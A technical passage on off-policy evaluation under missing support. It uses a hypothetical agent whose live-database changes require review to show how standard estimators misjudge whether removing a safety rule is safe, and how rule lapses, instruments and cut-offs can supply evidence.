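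Choosing h means assuming how far outcomes carry over to nearby cases, and the log may not contain the data to check that assumption. Ring and Schomaker illustrate this with height. To predict how well someone 1.80 metres tall will do in a job interview, it helps to know how someone 1.81 metres tall did. It helps much less in predicting whether they can walk through a door 1.80 metres high without bending down. If databases over 100 gigabytes run on a different kind of server, the 841 effective data points are useless for predicting their outcomes, because those points come from databases below that size.

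Ring and Schomaker apply the method to 58 children with HIV who were taking the drug efavirenz, to estimate how often treatment would fail if every child had a given concentration of the drug in the blood. At 1 milligram per litre, the lower end of the usual target range, four children had fewer than 1.4 effective data points each. Three of the four were the only children in the sample who did not take their medicine as instructed. Excluding them improved the support but narrowed the question.

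When Ring and Schomaker also separated the children by how fast their bodies broke down the drug, they found almost no support at that concentration for slow metabolisers. A slow metaboliser who takes the recommended dose cannot get down to 1 milligram per litre within 12 hours. As one remedy, they suggest asking about a different policy, under which slow metabolisers have 4 milligrams per litre and everyone else has 1.

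### Gaps further along a sequence

The running example treats each request as separate, but many systems make a series of decisions in which each one affects what comes next. In these systems, the log lacks both the outcome of a blocked action and every later situation that the system could reach only through that action.

Suppose that after changing a live database directly, the agent would update the programs that use it. The log contains no case in which the agent had just changed a live database without review, or had to deal with an outage it had caused. We therefore can't tell from it whether the agent would respond to an outage by undoing the change or by trying to repair the damage with further changes. The cost of 5,000 units per outage depends on which it would do.

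A table built from the log would not reveal this gap, because a context that never occurred has no row, whereas a blocked action in a familiar context shows up as an empty cell. To find the missing contexts, the owner has to follow the target policy forward from the blocked action and list the situations it could lead to. The log may include some of these situations because the agent reached them another way. For example, if a reviewer approved a change and the agent then updated the programs, those updates may be informative, provided the review did not affect the later steps.

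In a sequence, the log has to contain every step that the target policy would take, given everything that happened before it. The probability that the logging policy produces a particular series of actions is

π₀(a₁ | h₁) × π₀(a₂ | h₂) × … × π₀(a_T | h_T),

where hₜ is the history up to step t. A single zero makes the whole product zero. If a task consists of ten requests and each has an independent 2% chance of involving a live database, 18% of tasks contain at least one blocked step. With fifty requests per task, 64% do.

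Ring and Schomaker show the effect in the children's HIV data, which have four successive measurements of the drug concentration. A policy that keeps the concentration at 1 milligram per litre throughout has reasonable support for most of the children. If the concentration instead jumps to 10 at the third measurement and then returns to 1, support almost disappears from the third measurement onwards. The final concentration is ordinary, but hardly any child in the data reached it after such a jump.

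### Requests that people stopped making

The example so far assumes that the same 20,000 live requests would arrive with or without the rule. In the value formula, Pr(x) is how often each context comes up, and the owner takes it from the log. But people who know about a rule adjust to it. A developer who expects to wait for a reviewer may change the database by hand or give up on the change. The agent's log shows neither, so the number of blocked requests can understate how often the agent would take the action without the rule.

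The extra requests may also differ in risk from those in the log. Suppose that developers mostly sent the agent routine changes, because they expected reviewers to turn down anything complicated. After the rule is removed, 80,000 further requests arrive, each of which would also save 1 unit if it went well:

| Live requests | Number | Probability of an outage | Expected outages | Total gain or loss |
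|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have come anyway | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 units gained |
| New after removal | 80,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 40 | 120,000 units lost |

An owner who somehow knew the exact outage rate for the 20,000 logged requests would remove the rule expecting to gain 10,000 units, but would instead lose 110,000.

The log can also overstate demand. If the agent retries every time the rule blocks it, the log may count one job several times. To find out which way demand would move, the owner can compare the number of live requests before and after the rule took effect, check how many changes people made by hand, and ask the developers what they do instead of using the agent.

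### A good record under the rule

The agent made no direct changes to live databases, so its clean safety record is not evidence that the rule is unnecessary. Treating it as evidence is the most common misreading of such a log. A clean record over 20,000 direct changes would be evidence, because at the break-even rate it would happen only about 2% of the time.

The mistake is harder to see when it is built into a model. Suppose the owner trains a model to predict outages from the type of database, so that only risky requests go to review. Because reviewers have caught the dangerous changes to live databases, the model will rate live databases as safe. The owner would then exempt from review the requests in which the rule was preventing outages.

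*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case in medicine, a project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

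The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) later added in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

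For patients with asthma, a model of this kind learns

E[Y | asthma] = Σₐ π₀(a | asthma) q(asthma, a),

which is the average outcome under the care that they actually received. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needed q(asthma, home), the outcome without that care. Acting on the prediction could have kept patients out of hospital because hospital treatment had worked so well for others like them. Caruana points out that the same prediction could be right for another purpose. An insurer estimating how many of its customers will survive wants the risk under the usual care.

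The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Testing them on more patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care, so a low predicted risk for patients with asthma would have counted as correct. The team assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but feared there were others they had not found. They instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

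Intensive care was usual practice for patients with asthma but not a strict rule, so some of them may have received less care. The gap may then be a chance gap or only thin support. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of them received intensive care and 5% of those died, while 30% of the others died. The overall death rate would be 6.25%, which looks reassuring. An analyst who knew which care each patient had received could find the 30% death rate, though it might understate the danger if doctors had withheld intensive care only from the mildest cases. Under a strict rule, the data would include no patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Even the exceptions would not have helped much in the pneumonia data, because the 46 features recorded for each patient do not include whether the patient received intensive care.

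Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets two decades later. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a person can inspect each part as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it too scored asthma as lowering the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason, and nobody had noticed this in the original project.

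They offer two ways to repair the asthma score. An expert can delete it, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither repair recovers the missing outcomes. The scores are in log odds, so setting the asthma score to +1 would multiply the predicted odds of death by about 2.7, and setting it to +0.2 would multiply them by about 1.2. Data from patients in intensive care cannot show which is closer to the truth for patients at home.

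The same data also have a gap unrelated to treatment. The recorded heart rate is zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff either did not measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes the normal rates for adults. The fitted graph still runs straight across this range, as if the risk there were known. Caruana and colleagues found the gap only because the graph looked odd and they checked the records.

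## What the standard estimators report anyway

The fitted graph gave a risk for heart rates that no patient had. The standard methods of off-policy evaluation also produce a value whether or not the log has the data needed to estimate it. From the agent's million records, the four methods in common use estimate the value without the rule as 0.98, 1.00 or somewhere in between, and none of these results depends on p.

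### Importance weighting

The formula for importance weighting is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Statisticians call the method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse propensity scoring (IPS). *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) still describes it as one of the cornerstones of practical off-policy evaluation.

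With weights of 1 for direct changes to test copies and 0 for reviews, the estimate from the agent's log is 980,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.98.

A direct change to a live database would have a weight of 1/0, but the software raises no error because it sums only over actions in the log. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, describe a system that can show three items in six orders but always uses the same one. The target policy would use that order 10% of the time, so that order's weight is 0.1, and the other five weights are undefined. Importance weighting still returns an estimate, based only on the logged order. Leaving the other five out of the sum gives the same estimate as including them with an outcome of zero.

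Sachdeva and colleagues derive the size of the error. If U(x) is the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in context x, then

E[V̂] − V(π) = −Σₓ Pr(x) Σ_{a in U(x)} π(a | x) q(x, a).

For an action with support, the π₀ in the weight cancels the action's frequency in the log, leaving the correct term. The sum omits the terms for unsupported actions, so the error is their total with the sign reversed. For the agent, the error is −0.02 × (1 − 5,000p), or 100p − 0.02, which is zero only at the break-even rate. Tanaka and colleagues describe the error as underestimation, which is right for sales or viewing time because these cannot be negative. But if the blocked action does more harm than good on average, importance weighting overestimates the value of allowing it.

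The value with the rule is also 0.98, so the owner would conclude that removing the rule changes nothing. The two values match only because the example codes a review as 0, and importance weighting also puts a zero in place of each missing outcome. If the owner adds a constant to every outcome, the observed outcomes shift by that constant but the missing ones still count as zero. The table shows each estimate converted back to the original units.

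| Event coded as 0 | Successful direct change | Review | Outage | Estimate without the rule | Apparent effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1 | 0 | −4,999 | 0.98 | none |
| Successful direct change | 0 | −1 | −5,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 gained |
| Outage | 5,000 | 4,999 | 0 | −99.00 | 99.98 lost |

The same log supports three different conclusions. The middle row uses the natural coding for harms, which scores a request that went well as zero and anything worse as a negative number. This coding treats the missing changes as if they had the best possible outcome.

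### The self-normalised form

The self-normalised estimator, which statisticians call the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

For the agent, this is 980,000 / 980,000 = 1.00. The reviews have zero weight, so only the test copies remain in the numerator and denominator. The estimate would be right if live databases were as safe as test copies.

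Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommended self-normalization because plain importance weighting can mislead a program that searches for the best policy. In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 1 to k, and the logging policy picks outputs at random. The program tries to minimise a loss that is −2 when the output equals the input and −1 otherwise. If no input appears twice in the log, a policy that copies every logged choice has an estimated loss of −k or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2. Adding 2 to every loss makes each one 0 or 1, and any policy that avoids every logged choice then has an estimated loss of 0, the same as a perfect policy.

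The self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the logged outcomes, so it can never be worse than the worst logged outcome. Adding a constant to the outcomes moves the estimate by exactly that constant, so all three codings in the table would give 1.00. The agent's logged outcomes are all 0 or 1, so no self-normalised estimate from them can be negative, even though the true value would be −99 if p were 1. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the log grows, but they assume full support. Without full support, it converges to the average outcome of the target policy's supported choices.

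### Outcome models

An outcome model q̂(x, a) predicts the outcome of any action in any context. The estimator built on it, often called the direct method, averages the predictions over the target policy's choices:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a).

For the agent, this is 0.98 × q̂(test, direct) + 0.02 × q̂(live, direct). The log determines the first prediction, which is 1. The second depends on the kind of model the analyst chose.

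A model that uses only the action learns that direct changes have outcome 1 and reviews have outcome 0. It predicts 1 for a direct change to a live database and gives a value of 1.00. A model that uses only the context learns that test copies have outcome 1 and live databases have outcome 0, so it predicts 0 for the same change and gives a value of 0.98. Both models predict every outcome in the log exactly. Testing them on held-out records would not help choose between them, because those records also contain no direct changes to live databases.

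Including both the action and the type of database in a linear regression does not solve the problem. The agent in the log makes a direct change exactly when the database is a test copy, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Many programs handle this by slightly penalising large coefficients, which splits the effect equally between the two variables. The prediction for a direct change to a live database is then about 0.5, while the actual value is 0.99.

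### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from an outcome model and uses importance weighting to correct the model's errors on the logged records:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) showed that the doubly robust estimator is accurate if either the outcome model or the model of the logging policy is good. But the estimator can correct the outcome model's predictions only for actions that the log contains, so it can be wrong about other actions even though the agent's owner knows the logging policy exactly.

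Suppose a poor model predicts 0.9 for direct changes to test copies and 0.7 for direct changes to live databases. Without correction, its estimate is 0.896. The doubly robust correction adds 0.98 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.098, which raises the estimate to 0.994. This removes the error for test copies but leaves the 0.7 for live databases unchanged. The three models in the previous section have little or no error on the log, so the correction is essentially zero and the doubly robust estimator gives the same estimates as they do. *DOLCE* (2025) shows that, in general, the estimator's bias equals the model's average error on the unsupported actions multiplied by how often the target policy takes them.

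| Estimator | Outcome implied for a direct change to a live database | Value without the rule | Correct only if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0 | 0.98 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Self-normalised | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Outcome model, action only | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Outcome model, context only | 0 | 0.98 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Outcome model, both with a penalty | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Doubly robust | same as its outcome model | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0 to 1 in 5,000 |

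With the outcomes coded as in the running example, every estimate in the table is at least 0.98, so none indicates that removing the rule could do harm. The six estimates agree to within 0.02 because each estimator fills in the missing outcomes with a number between 0 and 1, the only outcomes in the log. An analyst who ran all six might mistake this agreement for evidence that removing the rule is safe.

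### Narrow intervals and clipped weights

The usual measures of uncertainty make these estimates look very precise. The standard error of the importance-weighted estimate is 0.00014, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.9797 to 0.9803. If p is 1/1,000, the true value is 0.90, about 570 standard errors below the estimate. The self-normalised estimate has a standard error of zero, because every record with nonzero weight has the same outcome. The bootstrap also gives narrow intervals, because it resamples the log, which contains no direct changes to a live database. A larger log would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the true value.

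Douglas and colleagues describe the extreme case, a log that contains only actions the target policy would never take. Every weight is then zero, so the estimate is always zero and has no variance.

Clipping is meant for actions that the logging policy took very rarely, where a few records can have enormous weights and make the estimate erratic. Analysts cap the weights at some maximum M, accepting some bias in return for less variance. The blocked action has no records and therefore no weights to clip, and the agent's weights are all 0 or 1, so a cap at any M above 1 changes nothing.

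*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on Bing, sets the largest weights to zero and calculates a separate interval for each of the two kinds of uncertainty. The first interval reflects the limited sample and shrinks as the log grows. The second reflects the cases that the logging policy explored too little, and shrinks only if the system explores them more.

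The study tested this on 22 million pages of search results, collected over five weeks while Bing randomly varied the threshold for showing advertisements prominently. Bing multiplied the threshold by a factor that was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The interval for missing exploration grew sharply for thresholds outside the range that Bing had tried. Within the range, the estimates for a threshold about 18% lower closely matched what happened on a separate set of pages where Bing had actually lowered it.

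### Using the average weight as a check

There is a simple warning sign that the estimators do not show by default. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for any target policy,

E[(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ] + missing mass = 1.

Each supported action contributes π₀ × (π/π₀) = π to the expected average weight. The expected average therefore equals the share of the target policy's choices that have support, and the rest is the missing mass. For the agent, the average weight is 0.98 and the missing mass is 0.02. The calculation requires only both policies' probabilities for the logged actions, not the outcomes.

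With a finite log, the average weight differs somewhat from its expected value. Sachdeva and colleagues bound the probability of a difference larger than ε by 2 exp(−2nε²p_min²), where p_min is the logging policy's smallest nonzero probability of taking any action. For the agent, p_min is 1, so with a million records the average is within 0.002 of its expected value with a probability above 99.9%. If the rule had instead let through 1 in 100 live requests at random, the average weight would be about 1.00 with a standard error of 0.0014, which the owner could easily distinguish from 0.98.

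*Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) turns the average weight into a statistical test. The paper's simulated logs had 100,000 records and ten possible actions, with the rarest action unavailable in some share of the records. The test rarely missed the gap when that share was 10% or more, and was less reliable below that. One version of the test uses a policy that picks all actions equally often. For the agent, that version would give an average weight of 0.5, mostly because test copies never went to review, and the owner isn't asking about test copies. The owner should calculate the average for the actual target policy.

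The check can also miss a rule, especially when the rule is a separate filter. London and Joachims mention filters that stop a recommender from showing adult content to minors. These filters change the final action, but the log may keep the probability that the recommender gave that action before filtering. Suppose the agent on its own would carry out 90% of live-database requests directly and send 10% to review, but a filter turns every direct change into a review. The log then shows each live request as a review with probability 0.1, although the true probability was 1. The target policy is the agent without the filter, which also chooses review with probability 0.1, so every weight is 1 and the check passes, even though the missing mass is 1.8%. Recording the probabilities after the filter would lower the average weight to 0.982 and reveal the gap.

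*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) describes another failure. When analysts don't know the logging probabilities, they often estimate them from how frequently each action occurs, ignoring the context. Jeunen and London prove that the expected average weight is then 1 for any target policy. The agent changed 98% of all databases directly, so this method would give each direct change a weight of 1/0.98. The average weight would be exactly 1, and the importance-weighted estimate of the value would be 1.00.

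In their simulation, one action has an average reward of 0.7 for everyone. The other has a reward of 1 for one group of users and 0 for the rest, and the logging policy mostly showed it to the users who liked it. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the logging policy chose the wrong action 10% of the time. Ignoring the context makes the second action appear to be worth 0.9 if everyone gets it, but its true value is 0.5. Even with 2 million records, the method picked the wrong action unless the logging policy had been close to random.

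Effective sample size is another common diagnostic. Its usual formula is (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ², which is low when a few records dominate the estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) benchmarks methods for choosing which k cases receive a treatment. In that benchmark, importance weighting had larger errors when the effective sample size was low and when more support was missing. Under a strict rule, support is missing but the effective sample size stays high. In the agent's log, it is 980,000 out of a million. The benchmark also raises any action probability below 0.02 to 0.02, which would make the blocked action look like one that the agent takes 2% of the time.

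### Choosing a policy with unlimited data

Sachdeva and colleagues mainly study programs that search a large set of policies for the one with the best estimate. They prove that missing support can ruin such a search even with unlimited data. If outcomes lie between r_min and r_max, and D is the largest missing mass of any policy in the set, then in some possible world the search can return a policy that is worse than the best one by at least

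(r_max − r_min) × D.

The proof uses a case where every logged action has the worst outcome and every unlogged action has the best. The best policy uses as many unlogged actions as possible, but importance weighting counts their outcomes as zero, so the search can return a policy that never uses them. This step requires r_min to be zero or more. If all outcomes are zero or below, the search can fail in the opposite case, where logged actions have the best outcome and unlogged actions have the worst. It can then choose the unlogged actions because zero is at least as high as any outcome in the log.

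Their example is of this second kind. Rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy has a value of −0.1, and a bad one has a value of −0.7. Suppose 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported and each has a reward of −1. Importance weighting leaves out the −0.6 that these choices contribute, so the bad policy also appears to have a value of −0.1.

The agent's owner faces the same danger after coding a successful direct change as 0. Outcomes then range from −5,000 to 0, and the missing mass is 0.02, so by the formula the loss could be as large as 100 units per request. Importance weighting would estimate 0 for the agent without the rule and −0.02 for the agent with it, which favors removing the rule. If every direct change to a live database caused an outage, removing the rule would lower the average outcome by 99.98 units per request.

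### Three remedies

The first remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues consider is to forbid every action without support and redistribute its probability among the supported ones. We can then use the log to evaluate the resulting policy without bias. But in live databases the only supported action is review, so forbidding the rest restores the rule. The remedy can also take a lot of computation, because before every new decision the system has to work out what the old logging policy would have done.

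The second is to fill in the missing outcomes explicitly, by adding

(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{a in U(xᵢ)} π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a)

to the importance-weighted estimate. The predictions q̂ can come from a regression, in which case the bias is again the regression's error on the missing actions. A cautious analyst can instead use the worst possible outcome. Sachdeva and colleagues justify this by pointing out that logging policies tend to avoid actions because they are bad, which is also why people write rules. For the agent, the worst outcome is −4,999 and the estimate is −99, the same as from the coding that sets an outage to zero.

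The third remedy is to consider only policies whose missing mass is at most some limit κ. With κ = 0.01, the agent could change half of the live databases directly. The search program can apply this limit without the full logging policy by keeping the average weight above roughly 1 − κ. In practice, this means adding a constant to every reward before the search and trying several constants. The limit restricts how often a policy does something untested, but not how bad the result can be. If each outage counts as a loss of 5,000 units, a policy that meets the κ = 0.01 limit could still lose about 50 units per request.

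Sachdeva and colleagues propose a method called MinSup for choosing the constant. It estimates the value of a policy that prefers the logging policy's rarest actions and assigns that value to the missing choices. The assumption is that the rarest actions most resemble the ones the logging policy never took. The agent took only one action in each context, so its rarest actions are its usual ones, with a value of 0.98. MinSup therefore estimates the value without the rule at 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996, which also does not depend on p.

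### How the remedies performed

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the methods on two data sets in which they knew the reward of every action. The first, CIFAR10, contains small images in ten classes. Each action was a guess at the class, with a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second describes each credit-card transaction with 28 numbers. The researchers ignored the fraud labels, used 20 of the numbers as the context, and treated the other eight as the rewards of eight possible actions. To create gaps in support, they made the logging policy favour its preferred actions more strongly and set every probability below 0.01 to zero.

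As the gaps grew, policies learned with plain importance weighting got worse on both data sets. Forbidding unsupported actions also did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best action. Filling in the missing rewards with a regression tended to work better than assuming the worst. Only the doubly robust estimator and the limit on missing mass did well on both data sets.

On CIFAR10, the original logging policy classified 57% of the test images correctly. A policy learned under the limit, with MinSup choosing the constant, classified 88.4% correctly when 43% of the actions had no support, and 84.7% when 81% had none. (The paper's table labels these figures as error rates, but they are evidently accuracies.) With perfect knowledge of the best constant, the second figure would have been 85.2%.

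Sachdeva and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on rules against harm. They shifted the rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0], which doesn't change which policy is best. Plain importance weighting became much worse because it implicitly gives untested actions a reward of zero. Zero was the lowest possible reward in the original range, so it discouraged those actions, but it was the highest after the shift. Limiting the missing mass still worked well.

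In the second experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues trained the regression model on fewer and fewer of the input features, which made its predictions less accurate. The doubly robust estimator, the direct method and the regression-based filling all got substantially worse. The limit on missing mass was unaffected because it does not use a regression. They recommend this limit for most practical uses, especially when the regression might be wrong.

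These results come from an easier problem than the agent's. An action missing for one image was often available for similar images, so a regression had relevant cases to learn from. The loss from a wrong guess was at most 1, so the experiments did not test how the methods handle a rare outcome thousands of times worse than the usual one.

### Newer methods

Later papers have not removed the limitation for a strict rule. *DOLCE* concludes that bias is unavoidable unless the target policy hardly ever takes unsupported actions or the outcome model is accurate for them, and adds that both conditions are hard to meet in practice. Natsubori and colleagues argue that a completely deterministic logging policy is harder to handle than the case most earlier work addressed, where the logging policy never takes some actions but is still partly random.

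Tanaka and colleagues developed a method for ranked lists that works with deterministic logging. Even if a system always shows a user the same list, which items the user clicks is still partly random. They replace the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities with the ratio of the probabilities that the user clicks an item. In their three-item example, the logging policy always puts one item last, where users click it 20% of the time. Under the target policy, they would click it 48% of the time, so its weight is 0.48/0.20 = 2.4. On simulated and real data, the method had much less bias than existing estimators.

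The estimator is unbiased if the value of a click does not depend on what else is in the list, and if every item that users would click under the target policy has some chance of being clicked under the logging policy. An item that the system never displayed gets no clicks, so its weight is again undefined. The weights for the agent's direct changes to live databases are also undefined, because the rule stopped all of those changes before anything random could happen.

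## Looking for past exceptions to the rule

The agent's log contains no direct changes to live databases, but the owner may find some elsewhere, since people and machines often break rules that officially have no exceptions. These lapses seldom happen at random, so the owner has to find out which requests got through, and why, before using their outcomes to estimate p.

### Testing the claim that nothing got through

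The agent's log comes from the system that enforces the rule, so a change that bypassed this system would leave no record in it. Databases usually keep their own history of changes, which the owner can check for changes to a live database that were never approved or were approved only afterward. An approval within two seconds of the request is also suspicious, because the reviewer can hardly have read the request.

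This matching should cover every change. If the owner checked a random sample of 300 out of 20,000 changes and found an approval for each, there could still be about 200 exceptions among the 20,000.

The owner should also check any accounts reserved for emergencies and look for wrong labels. If a database went live on Monday but kept its test label until Thursday, the agent treated it as a test copy for three days. Any changes the agent itself made in those days went directly to a live database, and nobody picked them for being safe.

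### Violations and emergencies

People who break a rule usually have a reason. Developers may skip review when a change looks trivial, for example, and their violations then show only how often trivial-looking changes fail without review. Without further assumptions, violations can be used to estimate the average outcome of breaking the rule only for the kinds of cases in which people broke it. If the records include everything that influenced the decision to break the rule, its owner can reweight the violations to represent other cases, but not the kinds of cases in which nobody ever broke it.

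How violations are discovered can also bias the estimate. Investigators look for a missing approval after an outage, while harmless violations go unnoticed, so the known violations may make the action look more dangerous than it is. If people hide the violations that went badly, the action will look safer than it is.

Emergencies are a common exception. Suppose the change history shows that senior staff made 150 changes to live databases without review, all in emergencies, and that none caused an outage. If p were 2%, the chance of no outage in 150 changes would be about 5%, so the 95% upper limit for p is about 2%, which is 100 times the break-even rate.

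| Probability of an outage, p | Chance of no outage in 150 changes | Effect of removing the rule, per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 97% | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 0.08 lost |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 0.98 lost |
| 1 in 50 | 5% | 1.98 lost |
| 1 in 10 | below 0.001% | 9.98 lost |

The 150 changes practically rule out a p of 1 in 10, but they hardly help to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 1,000. The owner who started with the prior Beta(1, 999) would now have Beta(1, 1,149), and the probability that p is below break-even would rise from 18% to 21%.

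Even this small gain depends on the 150 changes being typical, and they weren't. Senior staff know the databases well and may make fewer mistakes than the agent. But they were working in a hurry on systems already in trouble, which may have led to more mistakes. We have no reason to think the two differences cancel out. Consistency is also doubtful, since a change by an experienced engineer is a different action from a change by the agent.

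An emergency can also hide the harm, because a bad change cannot take down a database that is already down. If the database was down in 60 of the 150 cases, only 90 changes could have caused an outage, and the upper limit rises to 3.3%. The 150 changes are most useful for the narrower question of whether senior staff should be allowed to skip review in emergencies.

### Downtime and late adoption

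When the enforcing system fails, it may let requests through regardless of risk. Suppose the review system is down for six hours and the agent goes ahead when it gets no reply. Every live request in those hours then becomes a direct change. These changes identify the effect for the requests that normally arrive at that time, as long as the cause of the failure did not also make the changes more dangerous. For example, a network fault could stop the review system and also interrupt changes halfway through.

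Short failures provide few cases. If the agent receives its 20,000 live requests over a year, about 14 arrive during a six-hour failure. Developers who don't know that review is off will also send their usual requests, so the owner cannot learn from downtime what new requests they would send if the rule were removed for good.

Late adoption can provide more cases. Suppose some teams adopted the rule in January and others in July. The late teams changed live databases directly for six more months, but they may differ from the early teams in other ways. A *difference-in-differences* comparison removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. Suppose that after July, outages from all causes fell from 12 to 3 per 10,000 live requests in the late teams, and from 5 to 4 in the early teams. The estimated effect of the rule is

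(12 − 3) − (5 − 4) = 8 outages prevented per 10,000 requests,

or 1 in 1,250, which is four times the break-even rate.

This estimate applies to the late teams in the period when they adopted the rule. It assumes that without the rule, their outage rate would have changed by as much as the early teams' rate did. The assumption fails if the late teams adopted the rule because of a recent, unusually bad spell, since their rate would probably have fallen anyway. The data may also be old and come from an agent that made different mistakes from the present one.

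### Decision-makers of differing strictness

Some rules allow a supervisor to grant exceptions, and supervisors differ in how readily they do so. If each request goes to whoever is on duty, it is largely a matter of chance whether a strict or a lenient supervisor decides it. Economists call the supervisor's leniency an instrumental variable, something that affects the action but has no other connection with the outcome.

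Suppose two supervisors each handle 5,000 live requests. The strict one lets the agent make 100 direct changes, none of which causes an outage. The lenient one allows 500, and 4 of them cause outages. The estimate is the difference in outages divided by the difference in direct changes:

(4 − 0) / (500 − 100) = 1 in 100.

This is the outage rate for the requests that only the lenient supervisor would let through. The calculation assumes that both supervisors receive equally risky requests and that they affect outages only by granting exceptions. It also assumes that the lenient supervisor would allow everything the strict one would.

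The lenient supervisor's other 4,500 requests all went to review, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have turned out without it. They are probably the riskiest. The owner could use the estimate to decide whether every supervisor should be as lenient as this one, but not whether to remove the rule, which would affect all 5,000 requests.

### Evidence near a cut-off

Many rules apply only above a certain value, such as the rule that sends every database over 100 gigabytes to review. Even if nobody ever breaks such a rule, cases near the cut-off provide evidence, because a database of 99 gigabytes is much like one of 101. Cai and colleagues extend a curve from one side of the cut-off to the other. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) instead compares cases close to the cut-off on both sides.

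They begin with an *approximate propensity score*. For an action a and a context x, it is the average probability that the logging policy takes a in a small region around x, as the region shrinks to nothing:

s(a | x) = lim_{δ→0} (average of π₀(a | x′) over all x′ within distance δ of x).

The score for a direct change is 1 below 100 gigabytes and 0 above. At exactly 100 gigabytes it is 1/2, because half of any small interval centered on that point lies on each side. If the average outcome of each action varies smoothly with size, the log is enough to determine both averages at that point.

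To evaluate policies that act differently far from the cut-off, Narita and colleagues add a much stronger assumption, that the difference in average outcome between two actions is the same in every context. Call this difference β. With two actions, the value of the target policy is then

V(π) = V(π₀) + β × E[π(direct | X) − π₀(direct | X)].

They estimate β by regressing the outcome on the action and the local score, using only the cases within a distance δ of the cut-off. The estimate converges to the true value as the log grows, if δ shrinks slowly enough that the number of nearby cases keeps increasing.

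Suppose a direct change to a 100-gigabyte database causes an outage once in 100,000 times, so that β is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If databases over 100 gigabytes make up 2% of requests, the formula predicts that removing the rule gains 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 per request. But the risk may increase with size. If p averages 1 in 1,000 across all the larger databases, removing the rule loses 0.08 per request. An accurate estimate of β at the cut-off can therefore give the wrong answer about removing the rule.

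Narita and colleagues state that if the difference is not constant, their method estimates the effect only for cases on the boundary. That estimate is still useful for a policy that moves the boundary slightly, so the owner could use it to decide whether to raise the cut-off to 110 gigabytes. Narita and colleagues apply the method to the online marketplace Mercari, which used a fixed formula to decide which customers received a coupon. They predict that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than it cost.

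The method is harder to use when harms are rare, because it relies on only a small part of the log. If the log contains 2,000 direct changes to databases just under 100 gigabytes and none caused an outage, the upper limit for p at the cut-off is about 0.15%, or 7.5 times the break-even rate. Developers may also delete data to keep a database just under the cut-off, which would make the databases on either side less alike. The method can't be applied to the running example, which has only two kinds of database and therefore no cut-off.

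### Clozapine, a rule with many lapses

From 1989 to 2025, the United States had a rule of this kind for clozapine, the only drug approved there for schizophrenia that other drugs do not control. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of patients responded to clozapine and 4% to an older drug. But clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed patients to receive it only if they had regular blood tests. Under a later version of the rule, patients needed tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

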